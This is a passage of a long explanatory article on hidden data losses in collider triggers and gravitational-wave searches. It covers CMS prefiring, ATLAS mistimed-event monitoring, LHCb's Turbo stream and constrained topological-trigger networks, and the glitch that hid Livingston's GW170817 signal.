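With 10,000 pairs and an efficiency of 90%, for example, the trigger recognizes both muons in 8,100 events and only one in 1,800. It recognizes neither in the remaining 100, which CMS doesn't record unless something else sets off the trigger. The two recorded numbers are enough to calculate the correct efficiency and the total number of pairs.

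### Why tag-and-probe missed prefiring

This works because if one muon is not recognized, the other can still trigger the event. Prefiring removes the whole event, including the tag. If it deletes a fifth of the 10,000 pairs at random, the recorded data contain 6,480 events with two recognized muons and 1,440 with one. The ratio is the same as before, so the formulas again give an efficiency of 90%, but they give a total of only 8,000 pairs, with no sign that another 2,000 existed.

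The muon trigger also had a milder timing problem. At the start of 2016, each muon had a 1.5% chance of causing a prefire, or about 3% for a pair. CMS cut the chance to 0.5% per muon by adding information from detectors with better timing. *Performance of the CMS muon trigger system in proton-proton collisions* explains that tag-and-probe cannot measure this loss because the affected events "are usually not recorded at all", and that the published efficiencies do not include it.

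Measuring the efficiency with events from a different trigger wouldn't have helped, because the rules apply to the final Level-1 decision and so block a crossing for every algorithm. They should also block crossings chosen for the zero-bias sample, which would in any case contain very few of the energetic forward particles that caused the fault.

### Two years of certified data

People whose job was to look for trigger faults also missed prefiring. Physicists monitor Level-1 in shifts around the clock, using a continuous display of every algorithm's rate and plots of the energies and positions of the particles Level-1 finds. A first round of data certification, typically within 24 hours, compares the rates with reference values for the same number of collisions per crossing, and the trigger's output with that of software that emulates it. In the final round, physicists check the efficiencies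 measured by tag-and-probe. If everything looks normal, they certify the data as fit for analysis.

The CMS Collaboration does not explain why none of this exposed the fault, but the mechanism suggests some reasons. A prefire replaces one accepted crossing with its neighbor, so the total rate hardly changes. Emulation software that receives the same mistimed energies will make the same decision as the hardware. The drift was also slow, so shift workers saw no sudden jump. The plots of trigger timing that CMS produces for each run probably offered the best chance of catching the fault, but the affected deposits may have been too small a share of the total to stand out.

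The final check could not detect prefiring, for the reason already given, even though it measures efficiency directly. In 2018, physicists certified 1.36% of the collision data as bad on the basis of Level-1 checks, and only 0.016% because of problems in the Level-1 trigger alone. These figures suggest that crashes, dead electronics and other faults that certification can detect were rare, but they would be just as low if the trigger were losing events to prefiring. About 56% of the good-quality collisions that CMS recorded from 2016 to 2018 came from the two affected years.

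Both CMS papers that describe the discovery date it to early 2018, without mentioning who noticed the problem or how. Engineers made a simple repair by changing the timing delays in the calorimeter's electronics. According to Tishelman-Charny, they adjusted the delays three times that year to keep up with the radiation damage. *Performance of the CMS electromagnetic calorimeter in pp collisions* (2024) describes the remaining effect in 2018 as negligible. For the run that began in 2022, CMS also planned new weights that allow for the changed pulses.

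### Events that could not prefire

Stopping the fault did not correct the data already collected in 2016 and 2017. To use those data properly, physicists needed to know how many events had been lost. They could estimate this from a small sample that the trigger rules happened to have protected from the fault.

When Level-1 accepts a crossing for an unrelated reason exactly three crossings before an interesting collision, the rule against accepting neighboring crossings blocks the two in between. One of those is the crossing that would have prefired, so the trigger can still accept the interesting collision. CMS calls such events unprefirable.

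| Crossing | Event lost to prefiring | Unprefirable event |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Not accepted | Accepted for an unrelated reason |
| −2 | Not accepted | Blocked by the rule |
| −1 | Accepted because of mistimed energy | Blocked by the rule despite the mistimed energy |
| 0 | Blocked by the rule, so the event is lost | Accepted |

For every event it accepts, CMS stores the Level-1 results for the two crossings before and the two after. In an unprefirable event, physicists can look up whether Level-1 would have accepted crossing −1 if the rule had allowed it. If so, the event would normally have been lost. The share of unprefirable events with such an early signal is the probability of prefiring. The sample should be representative, because activity three crossings earlier is unrelated to the collision of interest.

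Unprefirable events are also rare, making up about 0.1% of any CMS data set, because they require two accepts exactly three crossings apart. *Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* gives 0.1% as the share of events that CMS lost. This is probably a mistake, because the Level-1 paper cited there gives 0.1% as the share of unprefirable events.

A million recorded events will contain about 1,000 unprefirable ones. If prefiring removes 20% of events of that kind, about 200 of the 1,000 will show an early signal, with a statistical uncertainty of 13. If it removes 1%, about 10 will show one, with an uncertainty of 3. The uncertainty comes from the usual formula for counting,

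√(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of unprefirable events and p the probability of prefiring. The smaller loss is known much less precisely in relative terms, but it hardly matters to most analyses whether they lost 0.7% or 1.3% of their events.

Physicists can then correct their counts in the usual way. If they recorded 800 events and the loss was 20%, they estimate that 800 / 0.8 = 1,000 events occurred. A sample of 800 events would include fewer than one unprefirable event on average, so physicists have to measure the probability of loss in a larger sample and apply it to the smaller one. This works if the larger sample has similar particles in the same part of the detector.

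Unprefirable events do not fully show one kind of loss. Even with crossing −1 blocked, an event must still pass the trigger in its own crossing, where the mistimed energy is missing, so some events will fall below the threshold and leave no record. The CMS Collaboration notes that standard efficiency measurements account for this effect. Tag-and-probe can detect it because the tag still triggers the event.

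### The size of the loss

The loss depended heavily on where the energy landed. CMS measured this loss in *Search for invisible decays of a Higgs boson* (2018), a search for decays into particles the detector can't see, possibly dark matter. The search focused on Higgs bosons made by vector boson fusion, in which a quark from each proton emits a W or Z boson and the two bosons merge. The quarks continue at small angles to the beam and become two energetic jets, which are the main visible trace of the event.

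Physicists describe such a pair of jets by its dijet mass, the mass a single particle would need to produce both. It rises with the energy of the jets and the angle between them, so the pairs with the highest masses tend to put a lot of energy into the calorimeter's damaged regions. In the search, the loss rose from about 1% at a dijet mass of 200 GeV to about 20% above 3.5 TeV (3,500 GeV). A high dijet mass also helps distinguish vector boson fusion from more common processes, so the losses from prefiring were largest among the events most useful to the search.

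Other analyses found similar or larger losses. *Performance of the CMS electromagnetic calorimeter in pp collisions* reports losses from a few percent to 80% for electrons, photons and similar deposits with more than 200 GeV of transverse momentum. The loss reached 80% only in a few critical regions, and few events contain such a deposit so close to the beam. *Search for dark matter produced in association with a Higgs boson* (2025) still corrects CMS's 2017 data for the fault. It reports a loss of up to 10% to 20% for events with an electron or photon above 50 GeV, or a jet above 100 GeV, in the affected part of the detector.

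Analysts usually leave the recorded data unchanged and apply the correction to simulated events, so that the simulation reproduces what the faulty trigger would have kept. *Search for invisible decays of the Higgs boson* (2022) did this when CMS repeated its earlier search with more data. *Search for exotic decays of the Higgs boson* (2024) gives the correction an uncertainty of 20%. If that means 20% of the correction itself, a measured loss of 20% could be anywhere from 16% to 24%, and 800 recorded events would imply between about 950 and 1,050 events before the loss.

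The correction adjusts the event count but cannot recover the lost events. This makes little difference for a common process, because 800 events give nearly as precise a measurement as 1,000. It matters more in a search for something rare, where a single striking event might be worth studying in detail. Any results from 2016 data that CMS published before discovering the fault could not have included the correction, although the effect on most of them was probably small.

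### The ATLAS stream for mistimed events

ATLAS had a related problem and found it much sooner, because it deliberately saved the evidence. Its trigger can't measure the top of a calorimeter pulse above about 250 GeV of transverse energy, which makes it harder to tell which crossing the pulse belongs to. Level-1 automatically accepts any event with such a pulse, so if it assigns the pulse to the previous crossing, it accepts the wrong event. ATLAS then can't accept another event for four crossings, and it loses almost all the detector's information about the right one. *Performance of the upgraded PreProcessor of the ATLAS Level-1 Calorimeter Trigger* (2020) notes that assigning a pulse to a later crossing is much less dangerous, because the event usually has enough other energy to trigger on the correct crossing.

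From 2016, ATLAS sent suspected cases to a dedicated data stream, which kept an event if the crossing just before or after the accepted one would have satisfied a trigger for jets above about 400 GeV. Most of these events had other causes, such as bursts of calorimeter noise, cosmic rays or coincidental collisions. ATLAS used software to filter those out, and trigger operators examined the rest one by one. By 2018 the software started automatically after each run.

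These checks showed physicists whether their repairs worked. In 2015, when the monitoring was still manual and rudimentary, ATLAS found 30 early triggers per inverse femtobarn (a unit for the amount of collision data), or roughly 120 in all. New decision logic cut the rate to 1.3 in 2016, and a new algorithm introduced late that year brought it to zero, where it stayed throughout 2017. In 2018 the operators found 20 cases and traced them to a narrow range of energies that the logic handled badly. A check that can find 20 mistimed events in a year of running is very sensitive, at least to the kind of fault it was designed to find.

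Some of the information in a mistimed event may be recoverable. Parts of the ATLAS detector read out several crossings at a time, so physicists can attempt an approximate reconstruction of the event they wanted, though without particle tracks. *The ATLAS Trigger System* describes a debug stream for events affected by failures of the online system. A similar stream would not have exposed the CMS fault, because the high-level trigger processed crossing −1 without failing and correctly classified it as uninteresting.

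CMS seems to have had the information it needed for a similar check, since it already stored the Level-1 results for neighboring crossings with every event it accepted. But its high-level trigger had no instruction to keep an uninteresting crossing when the next one looked interesting. The comparison is a little unfair to CMS, because ATLAS knew in advance that cut-off pulses were hard to time and built its monitoring around them, whereas the CMS fault came from gradual damage to ordinary pulses.

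The ATLAS settings would also have caught few of the CMS losses. In the region where CMS had the most trouble, a jet with 400 GeV of transverse energy has a total energy of about 2.5 TeV or more. That is a large fraction of the 6.5 TeV each proton carries, so such jets are very rare. CMS would have needed a much lower threshold, which would have left its operators with far more noise and coincidences to sort through.

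## LHCb's software trigger, which keeps reconstructed results and drops the raw data

The timing faults at CMS and ATLAS arose in the electronics that make the first trigger decision. LHCb, another of the LHC's four large experiments, removed that stage in an upgrade that began operating in 2022. Software now makes every trigger decision, so physicists can change any part of the selection by editing a program. But for most of the events it keeps, LHCb stores only what the software reconstructed and deletes the raw detector readings.

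LHCb mainly studies hadrons (particles made of quarks) that contain a beauty or charm quark, and looks for differences between matter and antimatter in their decays. Until 2018, a hardware trigger selected up to a million crossings a second by their calorimeter energy or muon momentum. *The LHCb Experiment* (2026) explains why the collaboration stopped using it. The upgraded detector was to receive collisions at five times the old rate. To keep the hardware's output steady, physicists would have had to raise its energy thresholds so far that they lost the benefit of the extra collisions. Beauty hadrons are also easier to distinguish by how far they fly before decaying, about a centimeter, than by their energy, and the hardware did not measure that distance.

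LHCb ran the new system until the LHC's last physics collisions on 14 June 2026. CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons* describes the four-year pause for upgrades that followed.

### Two stages and a disk buffer

The detector sends out about 4 terabytes of data a second from some 30 million crossings. *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger* (Evans, Fitzpatrick and Horswill, 2025) describes how the first stage, HLT1, processes this data on about 500 graphics processors, chips that do many similar calculations at once. HLT1 passes about a million crossings a second, or 1 in 30, and LHCb deletes the rest immediately.

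HLT1 reconstructs the paths of charged particles and searches for tracks that do not point back to a proton collision. A track's impact parameter is its shortest distance from the collision point. It should be near zero for tracks from the collision and is typically about a tenth of a millimeter for tracks from a beauty or charm decay. The two selections that supply most of HLT1's output pick out single tracks, or pairs of tracks, with a large impact parameter and high transverse momentum, using a learned classifier for the pairs.

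At an output of a million crossings a second, these broad selections keep between 65% and 95% of beauty decays, depending on the type. LHCb therefore loses between one in 20 and one in three of the decays that HLT1 could have reconstructed. Software chooses the thresholds by minimizing a total loss over 80 kinds of decay picked by physicists:

loss = sum of w × (1 − ε / ε_max)²

Here ε is the efficiency for one kind of decay, ε_max is the highest efficiency possible if HLT1's whole output were devoted to that decay, and w is the decay's importance, usually 1. A decay at 90% of its best efficiency adds 0.01 to the loss and one at 50% adds 0.25, which discourages settings that neglect any decay on the list. Decays that are not on the list add nothing to the loss, however few of them HLT1 keeps.

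HLT1's design also leaves gaps. The trigger used only tracks that begin in the vertex detector, the sensors closest to the beams. *A Downstream and vertexing algorithm for Long Lived Particles (LLP) selection* (2025) explains that this hurts searches for particles that fly more than about a meter before decaying, and proposes a way to include them. *The LHCb upgrade I* (2023), the collaboration's paper on the new detector, describes a baseline in which HLT1 rejects the busiest 7% of ordinary crossings because they take a disproportionate amount of computing time. The collaboration planned to revisit that cut once the detector was running.

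Events that pass HLT1 go to a disk buffer of about 30 petabytes, enough for around 80 hours of collisions. The second stage, HLT2, runs on ordinary processors. The LHC collides protons only about half the time, so HLT2 can keep up while working at half the speed of HLT1's output. At that speed, a full buffer would take about a week to clear, which fits Evans and colleagues' report that data wait for days and sometimes weeks. A bigger buffer would allow longer waits, but *A Comparison of CPU and GPU implementations for the LHCb Experiment* (2021) concluded that even the minimum number of disks, almost 3,000, was so expensive that buying more was unattractive. If the buffer is close to overflowing, physicists may have to make HLT1 more selective, which would lose more events.

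During the wait, LHCb measures the exact positions of its own parts. The vertex detector has two halves that open and close around the beams for every fill, the 8 to 10 hours for which the LHC keeps the same protons circulating. The halves do not always return to the same place, so alignment software calculates their positions by requiring that tracks from one collision meet at one point. This takes a few minutes, during which HLT1 continues with the previous positions. If those are badly wrong, HLT1 may permanently discard good events, but only from around 1% of the fill. Aligning the mirrors that help to identify particles can take a few hours, but only HLT2 uses the mirrors, and it can wait for the result.

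HLT2 then reconstructs each event as accurately as physicists could later and keeps about 100,000 events a second, according to Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*. Together the two stages keep about 1 crossing in 300, a far larger share than ATLAS or CMS keeps, partly because most of LHCb's stored events are small.

### The Turbo stream

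LHCb keeps its stored events small with a method called Turbo, introduced in its second run (2015 to 2018). Each HLT2 selection looks for a candidate, a set of tracks that could have come from a particular decay. A Turbo selection stores the candidate, the position of the collision, and anything else the selection's designers have asked for. CMS makes a similar trade in data scouting, but LHCb does so by default.

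Abdelmotteleb, Bertolin and colleagues (2025), in *The LHCb Sprucing and Analysis Productions*, give the size of each data stream in 2024 and the average size of its events. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate share of events:

| Stream | Share of events | Share of data volume | Average event | What LHCb keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 75% | 24% | 13 kB | The candidate and requested extras |
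| Full | 21% | 59% | 115 kB | The reconstruction of the whole event |
| Calibration | 4% | 17% | 177 kB | Raw readings from some detector parts as well |

If the year's 93 billion Turbo events had been as large as Full events, they would have filled almost 11 petabytes instead of 1.25. LHCb could have stored only a fraction of them, so Turbo keeps many events that would otherwise have been deleted entirely. But the reconstruction has to be right the first time, because the raw data needed to redo it is gone.

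Physicists can still correct some mistakes using the stored results. If the software overestimated every momentum by 0.1%, the J/psi would appear about 0.1% too heavy, and physicists could scale all the stored momenta down. But if the software joined part of one particle's track to part of another's, or missed a particle altogether, they could not correct the error from a normal Turbo event, because it does not include the detector readings that did not go into the candidate.

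Physicists can use the calibration stream to study such a fault even when they cannot repair the Turbo events it affected. The stream contains well-understood decays along with their raw data, so physicists can rerun the reconstruction and measure how often it goes wrong. They also reverse the detector's magnet several times a year, which makes particles bend the other way. If one side of the detector is less efficient than the other, results from the two settings will differ.

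The Full stream offers more protection. Physicists can apply new selections to it years later, and LHCb typically does so during the winter shutdown. The collaboration also assigned it to analyses that need a better calibration than the buffer allows time for. Measurements of W and Z bosons, for example, are very sensitive to small misalignments, and the best correction requires several months of data. Those physicists knew in advance that the immediate reconstruction would not be good enough, but Turbo is riskier when nobody anticipates the error.

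### The topological trigger

In 2024 HLT2 ran about 3,000 selections, most of which looked for one specific decay. The topological trigger looks for beauty decays in general. It provides LHCb's largest sample of them and writes to the Full stream. It searches for two or three tracks that meet at a point away from the collision. It doesn't need to find all the products of the decay, because physicists can add the remaining tracks later from the stored event.

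Simple cuts first remove the most obvious random combinations of tracks. A neural network then scores each remaining candidate from inputs such as transverse momentum, the quality of the tracks' meeting point, and impact-parameter significance, which compares the impact parameter with its measurement uncertainty. One network handles pairs of tracks and another handles triplets. Physicists train both on simulated collisions to keep beauty decays and reject ordinary collisions.

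As at CMS, an event is saved if any one selection accepts it. But this gives little protection to a beauty decay with no selection of its own, because the topological trigger may be the only one that can save it. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* warns that a model biased by its simulated training data could permanently reject entire classes of collisions.

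The original version used boosted decision trees with discretized inputs. Physicists divided each input into a limited number of ranges, and the trees received only the range a value fell in. If one range of transverse momentum ran from 2 to 3 GeV, for example, the trees would treat 2.3 and 2.4 GeV identically, so a small measurement error would usually change nothing. But an error that shifted a value from 2.99 to 3.01 GeV would move the particle into the next range, and its score could jump. The trees could also give a higher range a lower score if the training sample happened to contain more background there.

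### Monotonic and Lipschitz networks

For the run that began in 2022, LHCb replaced the trees with networks that have two mathematical constraints. The Lipschitz constraint limits how fast the score can change. If x and x′ are two sets of inputs and f is the score, then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ λ × (distance between x and x′)

where λ is a constant that the designers choose.

Suppose λ is 1, the trigger keeps candidates that score at least 0.70, and a slight misalignment moves a candidate's inputs by a distance of 0.02. Its score can then change by at most 0.02. A candidate that should have scored 0.75 will still get at least 0.73, and the trigger will keep it. Without the constraint, its score could fall to 0.40 if the network's output dropped steeply nearby. A candidate that should have scored 0.71 could still fall to 0.69 and be discarded. Any threshold has such borderline cases, but with the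 constraint, small errors can change the trigger's decision only in those cases.

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with all the others unchanged, never lowers the score. LHCb requires this for the lowest transverse momentum among a candidate's tracks and for their lowest impact-parameter significance. Suppose the trigger keeps a candidate that has a significance of 20 and scores 0.75. An otherwise identical candidate with a significance of 40 must score at least 0.75, so the trigger must keep it too. Tracks from a hadron that lived longer usually have a larger impact parameter, so in this example a longer lifetime cannot make the trigger reject a candidate it would otherwise keep.

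The Lipschitz constraint makes monotonicity easy to guarantee. It prevents the score from falling by more than λ for each unit increase in an input, so the designers can add λ times that input to the score. Because the added term rises at least as fast as the rest can fall, the total never decreases as the input increases.

In *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023) expected this design to remain reliable as the detector's condition varied and to be sensitive to long-lived particles, including undiscovered ones. The mathematics supports the first expectation, at least for small changes, but the second proved only partly right.

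### Long-lived decays that the networks rejected

The networks do not receive the lifetime as an input, so no constraint on their inputs can guarantee that the score rises with it. A longer lifetime changes several inputs at once, some of them unconstrained. In the network for triplets, for example, the score is allowed to fall as the apparent flight distance grows. Albrecht and colleagues found that the networks tended to reject beauty hadrons with long lifetimes.

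The cause was an increase in the average number of visible collisions per crossing, from 1.1 in the earlier runs to 5.3. When several collisions occur close together, the software sometimes combines two tracks from one collision with a third from another. The three tracks can appear to meet far from the collision, as though a long-lived particle had decayed there. The number of genuine beauty hadrons falls exponentially with lifetime, and only about 7% survive beyond 4 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The number of false candidates falls more slowly, so most long-lived candidates in the training data were false, and the networks learned to give all long-lived candidates lower scores.

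The remedy is to add a penalty during training:

total loss = classification error + λ × penalty

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not the Lipschitz constant. The DisCo version penalizes any statistical dependence between score and lifetime. This is stricter than necessary, because the trigger has to reject candidates with very short lifetimes, most of which come from ordinary collisions. The MoDe version allows the score to rise at short lifetimes but penalizes decreases at longer ones.

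Albrecht and colleagues tested both on simulated decays of a neutral B meson, with thresholds set so that every version produced the same volume of data. They fitted straight lines to the efficiencies above 4 picoseconds, which imply the following values:

| Training | Pairs, 4 ps | Pairs, 8 ps | Triplets, 4 ps | Triplets, 8 ps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 61% | 51% | 65% | 56% |
| DisCo | 58% | 53% | 62% | 58% |
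| MoDe | 61% | 57% | 64% | 62% |

MoDe did better because it raised the efficiency at long lifetimes without lowering it at 4 picoseconds. For triplets, its remaining decline in efficiency was barely larger than the statistical uncertainty. Albrecht and colleagues submitted the paper almost six weeks after the last collisions, but they do not say whether LHCb used either version to take data.

The loss is moderate, and physicists can correct for it in many measurements. *The LHCb Experiment* notes that efficiency often falls at long decay times. Analysts can estimate the fall by comparing a familiar hadron's recorded lifetimes with the exponential curve predicted from earlier measurements. Measurements that depend on the rare long-lived decays still lose precision, and analysts cannot make this correction for an undiscovered particle because nobody knows its expected curve.

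### Measuring efficiency with the rest of the collision

LHCb also needs to measure the trigger's efficiency on real data, because simulations do not reproduce a complicated trigger exactly. A random sample is too small for this. HLT2 selects one common beauty decay, in which a charged B meson decays into a J/psi and a kaon, about 10 times a second. At that rate, the 9 million nearly unbiased events that Evans and colleagues used to set HLT1's thresholds would contain only about three of these decays.

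LHCb instead uses events that would have passed the trigger even without the decay of interest (the signal). Beauty quarks come in pairs, so the same crossing often contains a second beauty hadron that can set off the trigger. The method is a form of tag-and-probe, with the rest of the event as the tag and the signal as the probe. *A framework and implementation for data-driven trigger efficiency estimation at LHCb* (Albrecht, Gooding and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

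For every selection that fires, LHCb stores a list of the detector hits responsible. Physicists compare these with the hits that belong to the signal. If at least 70% of the hits in each tracking detector match, the event was triggered on signal (TOS). If fewer than 1% match, it was triggered independently of signal (TIS). An event can be both, when the signal and something else each set off the trigger. The efficiency for the signal is

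ε = N(TIS and TOS) / N(TIS)

Suppose 800 recorded events were triggered independently, and in 720 of them the signal also set off the trigger. The efficiency is 720 / 800 = 90%, with a statistical uncertainty of about 1 percentage point. If 9,000 events were triggered on signal in total, physicists can also estimate how many decays occurred, including those that LHCb deleted:

N = N(TIS) × N(TOS) / N(TIS and TOS) = 800 × 9,000 / 720 = 10,000

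LHCb recorded 9,080 of these, because the 720 events appear in both groups, and lost the other 920.

The formula assumes that the signal is as likely to set off the trigger in TIS events as in all events. This isn't quite true, because the two beauty hadrons in a pair tend to have similar momentum. When one is energetic enough to fire the trigger, the other probably is too, so the method overestimates the efficiency. An invented example with 20,000 decays shows how large the error can be:

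| | Low momentum | High momentum | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decays that occurred | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Triggered on signal | 6,000 | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| Triggered independently | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Both | 120 | 720 | 840 |
| Estimated efficiency | 60% | 90% | 84% |

The true combined efficiency is 15,000 / 20,000 = 75%, but the formula gives 84% because four-fifths of the TIS events have high momentum. Physicists avoid most of this error by applying the formula separately to narrow ranges of momentum and adding the estimates of N. *Design and performance of the LHCb trigger and full real-time reconstruction* (2018) also divides events by decay time where appropriate. Dividing by decay time should reveal a decline like the one in the topological trigger, if there are enough long-lived decays to count.

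Albrecht and colleagues applied the method to simulated J/psi-and-kaon decays and obtained an efficiency of 97.3% for HLT1's two main selections. Three ways of subtracting background gave results that agreed to within 0.02 percentage points. All three rely on the independence assumption, so their agreement is little evidence that it holds.

The method misses events in which the signal and the rest of the event satisfy a selection together but neither would alone. This is a minor problem for beauty decays, where one study put such events at 0.5% of the total. A cut on whole events is more serious, because when HLT1 rejects a crossing for being too busy, it discards the signal and the rest of the event together. As with prefiring at CMS, physicists have to measure that loss in another way.

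Turbo probably limits the method as well. The method still works for HLT1, which passes on entire events, so HLT2 can find a signal that HLT1 overlooked. But when HLT2 misses a signal and a Turbo selection accepts something else in the same crossing, LHCb normally stores only the other candidate, and the missed signal is lost even though the event was kept. To measure how often HLT2 misses a signal, physicists need events from the Full stream or from Turbo selections that store more than their own candidate.

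## The neutron-star merger that automatic glitch removal hid in 2017

Gravitational-wave observatories can keep their raw data, while LHCb deletes most of its data because it has no room for them. Each gravitational-wave detector's main output is one number, recorded 16,384 times a second, which comes to about 130 kilobytes a second at eight bytes per number. In August 2017, the search software ignored the strongest part of the signal from the first neutron-star merger detected through gravitational waves, and people went back to the stored data within hours.

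### Strain, templates and glitches

A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another. LIGO has detectors in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, and the European detector Virgo is near Pisa. Each detector sends laser light along two perpendicular arms, kilometers long, and measures changes in the difference between their lengths. The change divided by the arm length is called the strain. The 2017 merger produced a strain of around 10⁻²², which changes the length of a 4-kilometer arm by less than a thousandth of the width of a proton.

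Two orbiting neutron stars gradually spiral inward, so their signal rises in pitch and strength until they merge. Search programs compare the data with predicted signals, called templates, and calculate a signal-to-noise ratio for each. GstLAL, the program that first reported the 2017 merger, used 677,000 templates.

A glitch is a short burst of noise from the instrument or its surroundings. The filters that do the comparison respond for much longer than a glitch lasts, so a loud one can produce false matches for many seconds. Dal Canton, Nitz and colleagues (2020), in *Realtime search for compact binary mergers*, describe how these matches effectively prevent the search from detecting real signals. The usual remedy is gating, which sets the data around the glitch to zero. A live search has to do this automatically, because astronomers need an alert before the light from a merger fades.

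### The alert from Hanford

The signal reached its peak at 12:41:04 UTC on 17 August 2017, after about 100 seconds in the detectors' range. *Multi-messenger Observations of a Binary Neutron Star Merger* gives the sequence that followed:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:41:06 | The Fermi satellite detects a burst of gamma rays |
| About 12:47 | GstLAL registers a candidate from Hanford alone |
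| 13:08 | Astronomers receive the first gravitational-wave notice |
| 17:54 | LIGO and Virgo issue a sky map based on all three detectors |
| 23:33 | A telescope in Chile photographs the source |

Kipp Cannon, one of GstLAL's developers, was leaving a restaurant in Tokyo when his phone sounded an alert at 12:50, as he recounts in *Back story of GW170817 and Electromagnetic Follow-up Observations*, a talk he gave the following March. Alerts normally took about 20 seconds, but this one was late. It came from only one detector, although all three were running, and only one of the six live analyses had found the signal.

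The delay happened because a network failure kept Virgo's data from arriving. GstLAL received no notice of the failure, so it waited five minutes for the data before continuing without them.

Livingston's data had arrived, but they contained a glitch 1.1 seconds before the merger. The glitch overloaded part of the system controlling the detector's mirrors for less than 5 milliseconds (Abbott 2017, *GW170817*). Similar glitches occur in each LIGO detector every few hours, and their cause is unknown. If the interval is three hours, a 100-second signal has about a 1% chance of containing one in a given detector. Cannon attributes GstLAL's failure to detect the signal in Livingston's data to a "known bug we had chosen to not fix", and adds that the team did not expect to be so unlucky. The developers had already fixed the bug in the next version, but the live search was running the old one.

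Cannon doesn't explain exactly what the bug did. The plot attached to the alert marked Livingston as off, so the software seems to have treated the detector as if it had stopped running. Livingston's signal-to-noise ratio was 26.4, compared with 18.8 at Hanford and 2.0 at Virgo. The combined ratio, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, was 32.4, the highest for any gravitational wave detected up to then. Livingston contributed about two-thirds of the sum of squares.

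Cannon thinks the other five analyses probably failed because of some combination of the glitch and the missing Virgo data. Later papers give part of the explanation. PyCBC Live, another of the six, could report a single-detector signal only when the other detectors were off. cWB, a program that looks for short bursts of any shape, does not gate glitches. It rejected the merger because of the glitch, according to *GWTC-1* (2018), the first catalog of detections.

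### Recovering the Livingston signal

The Hanford alert gave people a precise time to examine. When they plotted the Livingston data by time and frequency, the rising track of the merger was plainly visible, with the glitch cutting across it. The gamma-ray burst that Fermi detected less than two seconds after the merger strengthened the case. LIGO and Virgo had never sent a rapid alert based on one detector.

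To locate the source, analysts needed Livingston's data without the glitch. Pankow, Chatziioannou and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigation of the instrumental noise transient in gravitational-wave data surrounding GW170817*, write the data as a sum of three parts:

s(t) = n(t) + h(t) + g(t)

Here n is ordinary noise, h is the gravitational wave and g is the glitch. The analysts first gated the data with settings chosen by hand, zeroing 0.2 seconds and fading the data out and back in over half a second on each side. This was quick, but it removed part of h along with g. PyCBC Live then found the signal in both LIGO detectors, and a separate program combined the results with Virgo's data to make the sky map.

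Over the following days, a program called BayesWave estimated g and subtracted it, leaving n + h nearly intact. It models signals and glitches as sums of wavelets, short wave packets each described by five numbers. A real gravitational wave must appear in every detector in a related form, so one set of wavelets plus four more numbers can describe it in all of them. Unrelated noise needs a separate set for each detector. With ten wavelets per set and two detectors, the shared description takes 54 numbers and the separate one takes 100. If both fit equally well, BayesWave favors the shorter description and treats the feature as a signal. The glitch had no counterpart at Hanford, so only the separate description could fit it.

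Nobody knows the true shape of the 2017 signal, so the result is hard to check directly. Pankow and colleagues added simulated mergers to stretches of data with similar glitches, some louder, and subtracted the glitches in the same way. They recovered the masses and other properties without significant bias. *Modeling compact binary signals and instrumental glitches in gravitational wave data* (2021) later fitted the merger and the glitch together in the original data, with results consistent with the earlier subtraction.

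People also caught two other signals that year. Nitz, Dal Canton and colleagues (2018) report in *PyCBC Live* that analysts first noticed the black-hole mergers GW170104 and GW170608 while looking through the program's monitoring pages. Hanford was not in its normal observing state when the second signal arrived.

### What the delay cost

The gravitational-wave data remained available after the error, whereas a collider's trigger usually deletes the data it rejects. But astronomers also wanted to observe the light from the merger, and any light that telescopes missed could not be recovered later.

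The three-detector map arrived 5 hours and 14 minutes after the merger. It narrowed the search to 31 square degrees of sky, compared with about 1,100 from Fermi. *Multi-messenger Observations of a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017) records that the Las Cumbres Observatory's telescopes spent about five hours on galaxies in Fermi's region before switching to the new map.

The delay probably made little difference to telescopes in Chile, where the source did not become visible until about ten hours after the merger. Telescopes in South Africa might have been able to observe it sooner. A large telescope there took a spectrum 1.2 days after the merger, at roughly 17:30 UTC. At that hour on the first evening, astronomers were still waiting for the map. A prompt map might have allowed observations about six hours before Chile's, when the source was young and changing quickly (its ultraviolet light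 faded within two days).

If Hanford had also had a glitch, a later search of the archive could still have found the merger, but perhaps too late for anyone to see its early light.

### Changes to glitch removal

The developers of GstLAL have changed the threshold above which it removes data. In LIGO's first observing run, which ended in January 2016, the threshold was 50 standard deviations above the usual noise. At lower thresholds, GstLAL began to remove simulated mergers of heavy black holes, which produce stronger signals. For the second run, the developers raised the maximum total mass in the search from 100 to 400 solar masses. Raising the threshold for every template would have protected the heaviest mergers but let in more glitches.

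They therefore made the threshold rise with the chirp mass, a combination of the two masses that largely determines how quickly the signal's frequency increases. In a test by Sachdev, Caudill and colleagues (*The GstLAL Search Analysis Methods for Compact Binary Mergers*, 2019), this varying threshold removed more glitches than a constant one and still recovered all the simulated signals. They do not link the change to the bug that Cannon describes.

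PyCBC Live added automatic gating in the third run, from 2019 to 2020, with a fixed threshold of 50 standard deviations. Dal Canton and colleagues then ran the improved program on the 2017 data. The program removed the glitch, but a separate data-quality flag still marked the surrounding data as bad, so it excluded the Livingston data again. It reported the merger from Hanford alone, because it could now search single detectors while others were running. With the flags turned off, it found the signal at both sites. The new version would have produced an alert in 2017, but people would still have had to recover the Livingston signal.

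By the fourth run, from 2023 to 2025, software could gate glitches and produce a sky map within seconds, as *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* (2025) describes. But in *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) point out that GstLAL builds its model of noise from the data it searches. They suspect that discarding the most obvious glitches leaves it with fewer examples and makes it worse at recognizing the rest.

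### Secret signals and simulated ones

The mistake with GW170817 was unusually easy to notice because another detector and a satellite had recorded the same event. The collaborations inject artificial signals to find out what they miss when no other instrument has recorded an event.

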